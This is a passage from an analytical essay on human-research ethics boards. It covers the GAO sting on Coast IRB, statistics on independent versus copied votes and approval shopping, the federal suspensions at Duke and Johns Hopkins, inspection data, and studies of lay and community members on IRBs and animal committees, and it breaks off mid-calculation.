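Seven votes to approve a protocol are strong evidence that it is safe if the members make their mistakes independently. Suppose that one protocol in ten is unsafe, and that each member would approve 90% of safe protocols and 50% of unsafe ones. If all seven judge independently and all approve, the chance that the protocol is unsafe falls from 10% to about 0.2%. If one member judges and the other six copy the answer, the minutes would still show seven votes to none, but the chance falls only to 5.8%, the same as after a single vote.

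Coast seems to have been much closer to the second case. The primary reviewer, a physician named Dodd, told the other members that the protocol looked fine. Although Dueber insisted that every member had to review protocols thoroughly, the board's chair told the committee's staff that she relied on Dodd's recommendation and voted for the study without reading the full protocol.

A shared summary causes a similar problem even when every member is conscientious. If the primary reviewer doesn't mention the missing animal results, the other members can't take them into account. Social pressure can also lead members to agree, but a board can agree on a mistake without it.

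Money could bias every board member toward approval, because a sponsor that pays for a review prefers that outcome. Adding members doesn't cancel out a bias that they all share. Dueber replied that Coast's members were independent contractors who knew nothing about the company's income, which Stupak put at $9.3 million for the previous year.

The GAO test gives only mixed support to the worry that money influences boards. Fox and Argus were also independent IRBs, but they rejected the study. Kutz said that every board except Coast, which approved it, charged GAO's credit card. If money influenced Coast, it was probably the hope of future business. Coast had sent GAO a coupon for a free review worth $1,300, with the slogan "coast through your next study".

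### What an approval is worth

The value of an approval depends on how differently a board treats safe and unsafe studies. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 protocols are unsafe. A lenient board approves 99% of the safe protocols and 95% of the unsafe ones, or 986 in all. Of those, 95 are unsafe, so approval lowers the chance that a protocol is unsafe only from 10% to 9.6%. A strict board approves 90% of the safe protocols and 20% of the unsafe ones, or 830 in all. Of those, 20 are unsafe, so its approval lowers the chance to 2.4%.

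In general, if a share $p$ of protocols is unsafe, and a board approves a share $s$ of the safe ones and $u$ of the unsafe ones, then

$$P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{pu}{pu + (1-p)s}.$$

When $u$ and $s$ are equal, the formula gives $p$, so the review has achieved nothing. This is true even if the board refuses many studies, as the last row shows.

| Board | Safe studies approved | Unsafe studies approved | Approval rate | Unsafe share of approved studies |
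|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 891 of 900 | 95 of 100 | 98.6% | 9.6% |
| Strict | 810 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 83% | 2.4% |
| Picks at random | 747 of 900 | 83 of 100 | 83% | 10% |

The strict board turns away 90 safe studies, some of which might have led to useful treatments, while the lenient board turns away 9. But refusing more studies doesn't make a board's approvals informative unless the board refuses unsafe studies at a higher rate than safe ones.

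### Did Coast ever refuse a study?

At the hearing, Representative Edward Markey said that, according to Coast's own documents, it had reviewed 356 proposals in five years and approved every one. He counted 2,492 votes by board members, one of which was a dissent.

Dueber disputed this. He said Coast had approved more studies than that and that Markey might be looking at figures from its audits. He understood that Coast had declined some protocols but didn't know how many, and he promised to send a full list. He also said Coast had audited 50 to 60 protocols in the previous three years and had overturned some of the original approvals. Markey's total is exactly 356 times seven, so it may come from multiplication rather than a count of who voted. The 100% figure is therefore an allegation based on Coast's records and could be wrong.

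If the record is right, 356 approvals in a row is remarkable. Even the lenient board in the example, which refuses 14 protocols in every 1,000, would have less than a 1% chance of doing this. Having only one dissenting vote is just as striking. If each member had independently doubted only one protocol in a hundred, there would have been about 25 dissenting votes.

Figures like these may have an innocent explanation: a good board may ask hard questions early, so that researchers fix or withdraw weak protocols before the vote. Suppose a board's questions lead researchers to withdraw 60 of the 100 unsafe protocols and repair another 30. The board then approves all the remaining studies, 930 safe and 10 unsafe. Its approval rate at the vote is 100%, but only 1.1% of the studies it approves are unsafe, which is a better result than the strict board's.

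Something like this happened at Fox, where the protocol never reached a vote. A count of Fox's votes would therefore omit its most useful decision. Members may also settle their disagreements in discussion, which would leave few dissenting votes to count.

Coast sent this study back once, for simpler language in the consent form, and approved it a week later with all the risks intact. This is one protocol out of several hundred, and Coast may have made others safer. Still, the innocent explanation for unanimous approval requires evidence that the board's questions changed the risky parts of its studies. It would help to know how many protocols the board refused, how many were withdrawn after its questions, and how many were changed to make participants safer.

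The innocent explanation also depends on boards taking time over their questions, but Kutz cited a 1996 GAO report that some IRBs spent only one or two minutes on each review.

### Sponsors can choose their board

Khin-Maung-Gyi concluded from the test that the system was working, because two of the three boards had rejected the study and Coast was "one bad apple". Speers thought it "very naïve" to see the problem as limited to independent IRBs, and said that some institutions' own boards could have made the same mistake. Both had a professional interest in the question. Khin-Maung-Gyi's company was taking over some of Coast's studies, and Speers's association sold accreditation and had accredited none of the three boards.

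The test can't show how common boards like Coast are. Dueber reasonably asked why GAO had tried only three boards rather than 40 or 50. Even if GAO had picked the three at random, one failure in three would be consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%. GAO had instead looked for boards with light paperwork. Kutz said he couldn't tell whether he had found isolated cases or signs of a wider problem.

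But the optimistic reading is flawed whatever the failure rate, because a sponsor needs only one approval. If it can choose its board, two careful boards don't protect participants from a careless one.

The effect can be large even when every board is strict. The strict board described earlier approves 20% of unsafe protocols. If a sponsor can try up to three such boards and their mistakes are independent, an unsafe protocol has a 49% chance of being approved by at least one. The unsafe share of approved studies rises from 2.4% to 5.1%. Real boards would tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the true increase would probably be smaller. But a sponsor who knows which board is most lenient can apply there first.

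GAO found some evidence that researchers do choose this way. It created a fake IRB and advertised "Fast Approval!" on the internet and in newspapers. Five real companies made enquiries, and a sixth applied for approval of a new site for human trials involving invasive surgery. According to Stupak, a research coordinator said the low price and quick turnaround were the attraction. In *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, Paul Goebel, a former FDA official who had also worked for an independent IRB, told Katsnelson that a small number of real boards vetted studies carefully, while others offered a quick turnaround and took applicants at their word.

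Sponsors can have good reasons to approach several boards, but according to Less, some do it simply to get a trial running sooner. In 2002 the FDA considered making researchers disclose earlier boards' decisions. It dropped the idea in January 2006, after receiving 55 comments and concluding that shopping for approvals was not common enough to justify a rule. It also worried that disclosure would overwhelm boards with paperwork in trials with dozens of sites.

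Coast used the FDA's position as a sales pitch in its coupon, telling sponsors they were free to compare Coast with another IRB at the same time. If they preferred the other board, Coast would destroy its files on their study. Dueber, who said the coupon predated him, told the subcommittee that shopping was a real problem and that boards needed a shared database of submissions.

A database would cover sponsors who withdraw before the vote, as GAO did at Fox, and so have no written refusal to pass on to the next board.

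## Which rules followed the scandals, and do boards keep them?

Most of the American rules on ethics review boards date from the nine years after the Tuskegee story broke in 1972. New Zealand rebuilt its system after the Cartwright report of 1988. Both countries put more outsiders on the boards, and the American rules also set a quorum for meetings. But federal inspectors later found that Duke's board had met without a quorum, and that the boards at Johns Hopkins never discussed most new studies at a meeting.

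### From Tuskegee to the 1981 regulations

In Charge III of its report, the panel that investigated the Tuskegee study concluded that the government's existing rules for research on people were inadequate. It asked Congress to create a permanent national body with the power to regulate at least all federally supported research on human subjects. In 1969 the Public Health Service had run the study, called in the advisers and decided what to do with their advice. A national regulator could have taken that last decision away from the Service.

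In the National Research Act of 1974, Congress left review with the institutions that did the research. The Act required institutions that applied for health department money for research on people to set up an institutional review board (IRB), as GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) recounts. It also created a National Commission, a temporary body that could make recommendations but not regulate anyone.

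In its 1978 report on IRBs, the commission defended local review on the grounds that a committee inside the institution would know the conditions of the research better than a regional or national one. That knowledge helps a committee judge whether a particular ward can cope with a drug's side effects, but it does little to address the problem at Tuskegee, where the staff running the study gave the advisers reviewing it a reassuring count of the deaths.

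The membership and quorum rules took roughly their present form in January 1981, when the health department and the FDA issued closely matched regulations. Department rules from 1974 had already required at least five members with varying backgrounds. The 1981 rules reserved a seat for a nonscientist and required that member to be present for a quorum.

The five Tuskegee advisers of 1969 could not have held a valid vote under this rule because they included no nonscientist. Four worked in medicine or public health, and the fifth was a sociologist. Replacing one of them with a lawyer or a minister would have met the requirement, but three advisers' ties to the study would still have been a problem.

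In 1991 the health department and other federal agencies adopted the rules jointly as the Common Rule. The 1981 version had also banned boards made up entirely of men, of women or of one profession. The 2017 revision dropped these bans and relied on the general language about varying backgrounds, leaving the federal text on membership slightly less specific than in 1981.

### New Zealand gives lay people half the seats

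Cartwright blamed the weakness of the ethics committee at National Women's Hospital partly on its closeness to the researchers. In a passage that Coney quotes, she called the hospital "too small an institution and too closely associated with the Postgraduate School" to evaluate its own research. Bonham chaired the committee and also headed that school. Cartwright recommended replacing the committee with a more detached one, with lay people making up half the members.

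Requiring half the members to be lay people is much stricter than the American rule. On a committee of twelve with six lay members, the professionals need at least one lay member's vote to reach a majority of the full committee. An American board of twelve can have just one nonscientist, whom the other eleven can outvote.

After the report, New Zealand set up independent health ethics committees throughout the country, according to the Women's Health Council. Later governments reduced their number. In 2012, partly to speed up approvals and attract clinical trials, the government cut the committees from seven to four and shrank each from twelve members to eight, three of them lay. The five professionals on a committee could now form a majority without any lay support. This undid part of Cartwright's reform of the membership, but the committees remained independent of the hospitals, as the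 reform had intended.

### Registration without checks

The reforms that followed the fake-gel test of 2009 were smaller. Coast agreed to stop reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and to allow no new participants in those already under way, and then it closed. Its closure removed one careless board but did not make it harder to start another.

GAO's investigators registered an invented IRB with the health department. Relias Media reported that they also obtained a federal assurance for an invented device company. An assurance is an institution's written commitment to follow the rules on human research, which it must give before doing such research with the department's money. Department officials said they did not check whether registration information was true because they lacked the staff and did not think it worthwhile.

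GAO noted in 2023 that OHRP had since added disclaimers to its website stating that neither a registration nor an assurance means OHRP has evaluated a board's competence. The disclaimers are accurate, but they leave that evaluation to whoever hires the board, who may prefer a lax one.

### Duke's missing quorum

In December 1998 officials from the Office for Protection from Research Risks (OPRR), OHRP's predecessor, made a routine visit to Duke University Medical Center. The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999) reports that they found the IRB had met without a quorum and kept inconsistent records, and that the number of members voting varied from one protocol to another. The IRB had also failed to conduct "substantive and meaningful" review of studies already under way.

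The Los Angeles Times (1999), which obtained OPRR's letters through a freedom of information request, counted 20 violations. It confirmed that some meetings had too few members for their decisions to be valid. A study approved at such a meeting has no lawful approval, even if the vote was unanimous.

Two of the board's voting members were the director and assistant director of Duke's grants and contracts office. Duke Health, the medical center's news service, acknowledged that this office also administered the board. OPRR treated their membership as a conflict of interest. The recusal rule is poorly suited to this kind of conflict because it concerns a member's interest in a particular study, while a grants officer has some interest in nearly every funded study. The two officers would have had little reason to be on the board if they had recused themselves whenever grant money was involved.

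Some boards have since set their own rules on members. In GAO's sample of eleven organisations that run IRBs, some university and hospital boards did not let officials who raise research money serve as members. Some also required an unaffiliated member to be at every meeting, which the federal quorum rule does not require.

OPRR gave Duke until 1 February to produce a plan, but found that plan and a second one in April unsatisfactory. On 10 May 1999, OPRR suspended the enrolment of people in research, disrupting about 2,000 studies. Duke formed a task force, met the officials in Maryland and produced a plan that OPRR accepted, and the suspension was lifted on 14 May. Redford Williams, a Duke researcher who had to turn away a participant, said it would have been nice if OPRR had told the university to act "now-or else" at the start.

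Duke's plan included a second IRB, more members from the community and minority groups, and a new review of the studies approved at several meetings that year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rescinds Suspension of Research at Duke*, 274 studies stayed on hold until a committee reconsidered them.

Duke's chancellor for health affairs, Ralph Snyderman, admitted that the center should have moved faster, but he thought most clinical organisations were confused about what they had to document. Because of the suspension, James Jollis, a cardiologist, had to send home a man with chest pains on the first day of an experimental therapy.

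Snyderman may have been right that Duke was not unusual. Within a year, federal officials had halted some or all clinical research at seven other centres, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). *Protecting Subjects*, an update from the health department's inspector general, found that OPRR investigated only one institution on site between April 1997 and May 1998, then ten by March 2000. Boards may have been breaking the rules unnoticed for years, so the halts don't show that they had suddenly got worse.

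### Johns Hopkins never discussed the study

Ellen Roche, a healthy laboratory technician, volunteered for a Johns Hopkins study of how the airways relax. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug the FDA had never approved for inhalation. She died about a month later, in June 2001.

On 19 July, OHRP (2001) suspended federally supported research on human subjects at Hopkins and several affiliated institutions. Its eleven-page letter is unusually informative about how the boards worked. The inspectors had spoken to the chairs and 21 members, read the files of more than 60 protocols, and listened to recordings of two meetings.

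The board at the Bayview campus had approved the study without reviewing it at a convened meeting. The study needed a meeting with a quorum because it did not qualify for the faster procedure for low-risk research. OHRP found that skipping the meeting was normal at Hopkins, where boards handled most new protocols and nearly all continuing reviews without presenting or discussing them at any meeting.

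A subcommittee looked at protocols first and left some of its concerns unresolved. The minutes contained no sign that the full board ever dealt with them. The medical school's boards had not yet produced minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings, going back to October 2000. OHRP also found members taking part in reviews of studies in which they had a conflicting interest, and it worried that the boards lacked diversity.

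Board members who reviewed the hexamethonium study had asked several of the right questions. Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*, a commercial summary of the FDA's inspection record from September 2001, lists written questions about the drug's regulatory status, the dose and the animal studies. Nobody sent these questions to the investigator. The members may not have opposed the study, but they had doubts, and the board's procedures gave them no meeting where they could learn that colleagues shared those doubts.

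According to OHRP, articles linking the drug to lung damage were easy to find in medical databases and recent textbooks. The board also did not know that the chemical was labeled for laboratory use only. The first volunteer to inhale it had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, and the researchers gave it to others before those symptoms cleared up and before telling the board.

Hopkins's own investigation concluded that the board had lacked adequate evidence that inhaled hexamethonium was safe, and that it should not have approved the consent form. In *How Johns Hopkins University Medical Institutions responded* (2001), the institution defended itself on one point, explaining that neither the investigator nor the board had thought the study needed the FDA's permission, because it was basic physiology and did not test a treatment. This may explain why they did not apply to the FDA,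 but it doesn't explain why the board held no discussion.

The inspectors praised the boards' "sincere commitment" and the hours that the chairs and staff put in. They suspected that the medical school's boards had too much research to review. OHRP had already warned the institution in October 2000 that continuing review had to be meaningful and that members with conflicts of interest should leave the room for the vote.

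The suspension affected 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*. It lasted three days for most of the studies. Hopkins had to plan for full-board review of every protocol that did not qualify for the faster procedure. When OHRP lifted the suspension on 22 July, it noted a proposal to add a fourth board.

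OHRP found similar faults at other institutions. At Weill Cornell in New York, it could not always tell from the minutes when members had left the room, which put both the vote counts and the quorum in doubt. At Howard University in Washington, OHRP had found in 2009 that the board approved numerous protocols while still having substantive questions about how the researchers would carry them out. A member who still has doubts after such a vote has little influence, because the researcher already has approval.

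### Minnesota and the missing expertise

Dan Markingson died by suicide in 2004 while taking part in a University of Minnesota trial of antipsychotic drugs. He had joined the day after a court ordered him into treatment. The psychiatrist running the trial had supported that order in a written statement. Critics pressed the university about the case for years, and in December 2013 its faculty senate asked for an outside review of current research on people.

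The university hired AAHRPP, the association that accredits research-protection programmes, which recruited six experts and handled the logistics. The experts read a sample of 20 protocols and interviewed 53 people during a two-day visit. Their report, released with *A Prefatory Note on the Final Report* (2015), found "weak and often inadequately expert review" in the IRB's work between 2011 and 2014, and found that the board did not consistently consider whether participants could consent, or who could consent for those who could not.

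The IRB had set up two special panels to investigate concerns about psychiatric research. Each had one member with a background in behavioural health, but neither had an expert in psychiatry. The reviewers at first misdescribed the panels' membership. After the university complained, they corrected the description and said that their conclusion was unchanged.

The quorum rule lets a board vote on a psychiatric trial without a psychiatrist present, so having more people at the meeting would not have solved this.

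The University of Minnesota had asked the reviewers to measure it against "best practices", so not all of their criticisms are findings that it broke the law. They acknowledged that some records might be incomplete and that they could not verify everything people told them. But they heard so many doubts about the leadership's commitment that they did not attribute the problem to paperwork. Some staff said a few psychiatric researchers had created a "culture of fear" around efforts to protect participants, and a board's expertise is of limited use if staff are afraid to report the problems they see.

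AAHRPP had accredited the University of Minnesota's programme. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, urged AAHRPP to withdraw the accreditation and OHRP to investigate. In its last formal progress report, the university said it would carry out nearly all of the 63 recommendations by the end of 2016.

### One board for many sites

When several hospitals took part in a trial, each hospital's board used to review it. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, announced that it expected a single board to review each multi-site study it funded. Since 2020 the Common Rule has generally required this for research that the health department supports at more than one American institution. In 2022 the FDA was considering a similar requirement for the trials it regulates.

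The main argument for having a single board review a trial is that it avoids wasted effort. Twenty boards can spend a great deal of time reading the same protocol, and the trial can wait months for the slowest of them. Each may ask for different wording in the consent form without making anyone safer. If the treatment works, the delay also harms patients. A single board can also be a specialised one, which a small hospital could not assemble for itself. After Duke and Hopkins, it is hard to argue that many overloaded boards are safer than fewer boards that have time to read each protocol.

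When one board decides for every hospital, participants lose the second opinion. Suppose that five hospitals want to run an unsafe study, and that each board approves one in five unsafe studies. If each hospital's board reviews the study independently, the chance that all five approve it is about 1 in 3,000, so at least one will almost certainly object. If one board decides for all five hospitals, the chance that the study goes ahead at all of them is 1 in 5.

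On average, one of the five hospitals runs the unsafe study under either system. Separate review protects people at the other hospitals only if somebody tells their boards about the objection and they act on it. In practice the boards would also make some of the same mistakes, because they read the same documents from the same sponsor. The second opinion therefore helps less than one would expect from the 1 in 3,000 figure, but it probably still helps, especially when most reviewers would miss the danger and one specialist would notice it.

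Single review also loses some of the local knowledge that the National Commission valued in 1978. In GAO's sample, four boards based at research institutions also reviewed studies for other institutions. All four had routine site visits at their own institutions, but none made them to the outside sites. Two said they expected the other institution's compliance staff to monitor the research. This can work, but the people who approved the study are then in a different organisation from those who see it happening.

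Independent IRBs are likely to get much of this work because they have more experience reviewing research for many sites. Their share of reviews of investigational drug research rose from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. Over the same period, mergers, some backed by private equity, reduced the number of independent boards. With fewer boards, it is harder for a sponsor to shop around for a favorable board, but a problem that one company's reviewers tend to miss affects more trials.

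### Who inspects the boards?

In 2021, some 1,800 organisations ran about 2,300 IRBs in the United States. GAO counted the inspections that the FDA and OHRP completed from fiscal year 2010 to 2021.

| | FDA | OHRP |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections in twelve years | 1,599 | 88 |
| Average per year | 133 | 7 |
| Share of organisations inspected per year | About 13% | Under 1% |
| Studies examined per inspection | Up to 3 | 30 to 50 |
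| Attends a board meeting | Not a standard part | 1 or 2 meetings |
| Result | 4% led to official action | 42% found that the board had broken a rule |

At its average inspection rate, OHRP would take more than 200 years to visit every organisation it oversees once. The office had about 21 staff, of whom three or four worked on compliance, and it aimed for three or four routine inspections a year. It completed one in 2018, one in 2019 and none in 2020 or 2021.

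The two agencies' results are not directly comparable, because the FDA's 4% covers only its most serious category and two-thirds of OHRP's inspections followed an allegation of some kind. But even among OHRP's routine inspections, 52% (about 15 of 29) found that the board had broken a rule. The sample is small and OHRP did not pick the institutions at random, but the result suggests that inspectors who watch a meeting and read dozens of files often find something wrong.

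OHRP officials told GAO that their recent routine inspections had uncovered no major systemic problems, and that the FDA's inspections complemented their own. OHRP did so few inspections that it could easily have missed such problems. Among the boards that got formal letters from the FDA, the most common failings were inadequate minutes and missing written procedures. Poor minutes matter because minutes are often the only evidence of whether anyone objected.

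The agencies also choose whom to inspect partly from figures the boards report about themselves, and some of these figures are wrong. One organisation with eight boards reported the combined number of protocols for each board, which made its total workload look eight times larger than it was. OHRP did not verify the numbers.

Penalties had become rare since the suspensions at Duke and Hopkins. Over the twelve years, the FDA made eight boards stop some of their activities, such as approving new studies. OHRP imposed no restrictions on any board or institution for the rule-breaking it found.

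By December 2025 the FDA had changed its plans more than OHRP, according to GAO's updates on its recommendations. The FDA found that independent IRBs reviewed about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5% of the boards it selected for inspection. It now intends to inspect each independent IRB at least once every five years. Inspecting every IRB that often would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as the FDA can manage, so the other boards have no fixed schedule.

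OHRP was still working on a new method for choosing which boards to inspect and on better registration forms. It said staff cuts had slowed both. GAO's recommendation that OHRP assess each year whether it does enough inspections remained open almost three years after the report.

### Does anyone know whether review works?

Inspectors check whether a board follows the rules, but a board can have a quorum, keep excellent minutes and still approve dangerous studies. Neither agency had measured how well boards protect participants, although the health department's inspector general had urged federal officials to work on ways to measure this in 1998, and a presidential bioethics commission made a similar recommendation in 2011.

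The boards did not have the answer either. Nine of the eleven organisations in GAO's sample collected performance data, but most of it covered things like the number of reviews, how long they took and whether customers were satisfied. A board could do well on speed and customer satisfaction without reviewing research carefully. Eight of the eleven were accredited, but OHRP and FDA officials told GAO there was no evidence that accreditation improves a board's quality.

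It is hard to measure how well boards protect participants, because serious harm is uncommon in most research, a participant can be hurt in a study that the board was right to approve, and nobody sees what would have happened in the studies a board turned down. GAO suggested several ways round this, including peer audits of meetings and decisions, surveys of participants, and mock protocols, where the examiner knows in advance what is wrong with the study and checks whether the board finds it. GAO's own test with a fake gel was a crude version of the last method. With the boards' consent and in larger numbers, mock protocols could show how often different boards miss the same flaw.

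The health department asked its advisory committee for ideas in 2023, and in October 2024 the two agencies held a public meeting where experts discussed four approaches. The department had not adopted any new measures, but GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented because it had asked the department to bring people together and to adopt measures only "as appropriate".

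## Does a board's membership change what it approves?

The reforms in the United States and New Zealand rest on the idea that different people will make different decisions. A new member could change a board's work in three ways. She might raise an issue the others would have missed, such as a consent form that few patients could follow. The board might then set a condition, such as requiring the researcher to rewrite the form. Or it might refuse a study it would otherwise have approved.

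Researchers know a fair amount about which issues different members raise, less about how membership affects the conditions boards attach to approval, and very little about how it affects whether boards approve a study. One reason is that boards rarely refuse. If ordinary boards approved 98% of studies and boards with more outsiders approved 95%, the refusal rate would more than double, but a researcher would need nearly 600 protocols from each kind of board to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The main set of recorded IRB meetings covers 104 protocols.

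### Who speaks at meetings?

Charles Lidz, a professor of psychiatry at the University of Massachusetts, led the project that made those recordings. His team recorded one meeting of each of 20 IRB panels, with two panels at each of ten large medical research centres, and interviewed chairs, reviewers and staff. The researchers coded the transcripts for who spoke and about what. About half of the boards they approached declined to take part, so the sample may lean towards boards that were confident in their work.

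*An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making* (Lidz, Candilis and colleagues, 2009) reported early findings that the overwhelming majority of the discussion was between the chair and the members who had reviewed the protocol in advance. Other members joined in only in unusual circumstances. Reviewers with medical training played a larger part than community members.

*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) also found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed a lot to the discussion of 81 protocols at eight leading centres, while other members contributed little. Candilis and colleagues suggested that smaller boards might therefore review protocols just as well.

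A count of who speaks is not enough to support that suggestion. A silent member may have read the file and found nothing to add. The case for a large board is that a usually quiet member will occasionally notice a danger the reviewers missed, and 81 protocols may be too few to include an example.

*Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions* (2012), a trade report on another paper from the project, describes boards that did not always discuss all the criteria in the Common Rule. The panels discussed informed consent for 98% of applications, but did not discuss ways of minimizing risk for 37% or safety monitoring for 73%. Some of these gaps are probably harmless, since the staff or the primary reviewer may have resolved the issue before the meeting.

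### What community members add

Lidz, Simon and colleagues looked separately at unaffiliated members, whom they called community members, in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). They used the 17 meetings that at least one such member attended. Of the 249 people at those meetings, 29 were community members, or fewer than two per meeting. The project recorded 20 meetings, so three apparently had no unaffiliated member present, which the federal quorum rule allows.

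Community members were rarely primary reviewers, and in interviews they expressed hesitation about the role. As second or third reviewers, they were less active than other members in those positions. When they did review a protocol, they were more likely than other reviewers to focus on confidentiality.

Community members took a markedly greater part in discussing protocols they had not been assigned to review, and in those discussions they talked more about what the consent form disclosed. This may be because an assigned reviewer has to start with the science, which a lay member may not understand, while a member with no assignment can wait until she has something to say. Lidz and colleagues concluded that community members provided a nonscientific view of the protocol and consent form more than they represented a community.

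This is fairly good evidence that membership affects which issues a board discusses, because the researchers listened to real meetings instead of relying on members' memories. However, 29 people at a handful of elite medical centres are a small sample, and the comparison can't show whether a physician would have raised the same point if the community member had been absent.

The finding on confidentiality also conflicts with an earlier one. Rothstein and Phuong (2007) compared what physicians, nurses and unaffiliated members considered very important. According to Klitzman, in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* (2012), the unaffiliated members were less likely than the physicians and nurses to list protecting confidentiality and privacy, or overseeing research after approval. Perhaps unaffiliated members care less about confidentiality but talk about it in meetings because it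 is one of the few issues they can judge without scientific training. The two studies also used different samples, and either result could be due to chance. Neither study measured whether nurses or unaffiliated members were more likely to vote against a study.

### Consent forms and little else?

Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed members of the boards that review research by the National Institutes of Health's own scientists. Nearly three-quarters of the nonscientists who responded thought that reviewing the consent document was their primary duty. About 25 nonscientists (89% of those surveyed) and 84 scientists (62%) responded.

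The Common Rule doesn't divide the work this way, because every member votes on the whole protocol. In *Nurture input from community members*, Gordon, an IRB chair, likewise said that community members share responsibility for all the approval criteria. But there are sensible reasons for dividing it. One of Klitzman's interviewees explained that a doctor, who knows all the words in a consent form, finds it hard to read the form as someone with a sixth-grade education would. An attorney on one of the boards in the recording project said he could not make sense of the medical side. He concentrated on what the researchers planned to do and whether the form described the risks fairly.

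A board can go wrong by leaving the wording of the consent form to its lay member and the risk to its doctors. It can ask for a simpler form, as Coast did, without asking whether the study should happen at all. Judging whether a risk is worth taking requires some science, but also a judgment about what people should have to bear for the sake of knowledge, and doctors have no special authority on that.

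### Who gets the outside seat?

Klitzman's study gives the fullest account of lay board members. Klitzman, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, contacted 60 institutions between 2007 and 2009 and interviewed 46 people from 34 of them for about two hours each. Twenty-eight were chairs or co-chairs, and only one was a nonscientific member. The results therefore mostly show how the people who run boards see their lay colleagues.

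Many of the interviewees were unsure who community members should be or whom they should represent. Boards usually found them by word of mouth. One board's community members included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired research director. Another community member had once been the board's administrator and now managed the office of a research company whose protocols the board reviewed. One chair was pleased that clergy on his board had praised studies at their churches and helped to recruit participants. Klitzman thought this could create a conflict of interest, and it does seem inconsistent with the detachment that community members are supposed to bring.

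Brian Butcher is a similar case. He explained in *Community Member's Perspective* (2020) that he joined the board at Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana, as a community member after more than 50 years as a research scientist. He had served on IRBs for 25 years as a representative of scientists, and had worked at Ochsner for a time after Hurricane Katrina. The idea of joining came from a conversation with his own physician, who headed the board.

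Someone like Butcher may be a very good reviewer, and he could probably have spotted a missing animal result faster than a schoolteacher. But he is hardly an outsider to research, and his case shows how broad the legal category of unaffiliated member is. A researcher who compares boards with one unaffiliated member to boards with four may not learn how outsiders affect decisions, because the unaffiliated members on both may be retired scientists.

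Someone from the affected group may not know much about research in that group. One board relied on an American Indian adviser who turned out to know little about research in Indian communities.

### From an objection to a condition

Boards change many more studies than they refuse, so a member's influence is most likely to appear in the changes a board requires. The National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* describes a survey of studies that IRBs reviewed between July 1974 and June 1975, which included interviews with more than 2,000 investigators and over 800 board members. Boards approved 44% of the projects as submitted and asked for changes or more information on about half. These figures are old, and they don't show which members asked for the changes.

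The best evidence of a link comes from one of the chairs whom Klitzman interviewed. He said his board gave community members' opinions extra weight when it chose between asking for a minor revision and postponing the decision. If they found the consent form unclear, the board postponed. He also said that other committees at the same institution gave their community members less power. But this is one chair's account, and chairs have some reason to present their boards as respectful of community members.

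The 1970s survey also found that about a quarter of the boards required a unanimous vote. A lay member of such a board could stop a study by withholding her vote, even if she persuaded nobody, whereas under majority voting she might have to win over several colleagues.

### When a second committee reads the same protocol

Studies of how animal research is reviewed provide more direct evidence about approval decisions. In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee must approve experiments on animals, much as an IRB approves those on people. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited a random sample of 50 of these committees. Each committee submitted three animal behaviour protocols that it had recently reviewed, and another committee then reviewed them afresh, producing 150 pairs of decisions.

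The two committees' decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it. Plous and Herzog also reported that 61% of the protocols received a poor rating for clarity, research design, or justification of the type and number of animals.

The committees' decisions may be less arbitrary than this result suggests. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) reported that the committees in the study had approved 98% of their own protocols. If so, the original committees refused only about three of the 150, too few to show whether a second committee tends to refuse the same ones. The study could easily have missed a real but moderate agreement between committees.

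Committees rated their own institution's protocols much more favourably than outside reviewers did. Loyalty to colleagues or a shared view of good research could explain this. But a home committee also has better information, because it knows the laboratory and the researcher may already have answered its questions in person.

Plous and Herzog showed that the choice of committee can make a large difference to how a protocol is judged, but not that a committee with more lay or sceptical members would be stricter. Committees differ in their paperwork, habits and chairs as well as in their members' backgrounds. Most American animal committees probably had a similar mix of backgrounds, which suggests that much of the disagreement had other causes.

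### Committees full of researchers

Hansen and colleagues studied who sits on these committees, using public records laws to get the rosters of the 25 institutions that received the most NIH money in 2010. They dropped four institutions whose records were too incomplete. The average committee had 23 members, and the table applies the average membership shares to a committee of that size.

| Type of member | Average share | Approximate seats out of 23 |
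|---|---|---|
| Animal researchers | 67% | 15 |
| Veterinarians | 15% | 3 or 4 |
| Unaffiliated members | 10% | 2 |
| Other members who do not do animal research | 8% | 2 |

Animal researchers also made up 93% of the chairs. If all 23 members attend, approval takes 12 votes, so the researchers could approve a study even if everyone else opposed it. Hansen and colleagues added that members who will soon submit their own protocols have a personal reason not to offend one another, especially when they vote openly.

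Two of the paper's three authors worked for People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, which campaigns against animal experiments, although the paper declared no conflict of interest. Their employer is a good reason to be careful with their interpretation, but less reason to doubt the counts, which came from rosters the institutions had filed with the government.

Hansen and colleagues suggested that high approval rates might result from having so many researchers on the committees, but they did not compare any verdicts. They called for studies of whether composition and outcomes are related. Their own examples give this idea uncertain support. They pointed to Sweden, where lay people and animal welfare experts must hold half the seats, but their references for high approval rates include a study of Swedish committees from 1979 to 1989, when Sweden may have had a different rule. Still,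 it would be rash to assume that more lay seats automatically mean more refusals.

Some studies no longer go before a full committee. A 2025 review, *Institutional animal care and use committees and the challenges of evaluating animal research proposals*, reports that most American research institutions now allow a single member to approve a proposal. In those cases, the mix of members on the full committee matters much less than who picks the reviewer.

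### How often can one seat decide a vote?

Even a member who judges studies quite differently from her colleagues will rarely decide a majority vote. On a board of fifteen with everyone present, her vote settles the matter only if the other fourteen split seven to seven. If each of them independently favours the protocol with probability $p$, the chance of that split is

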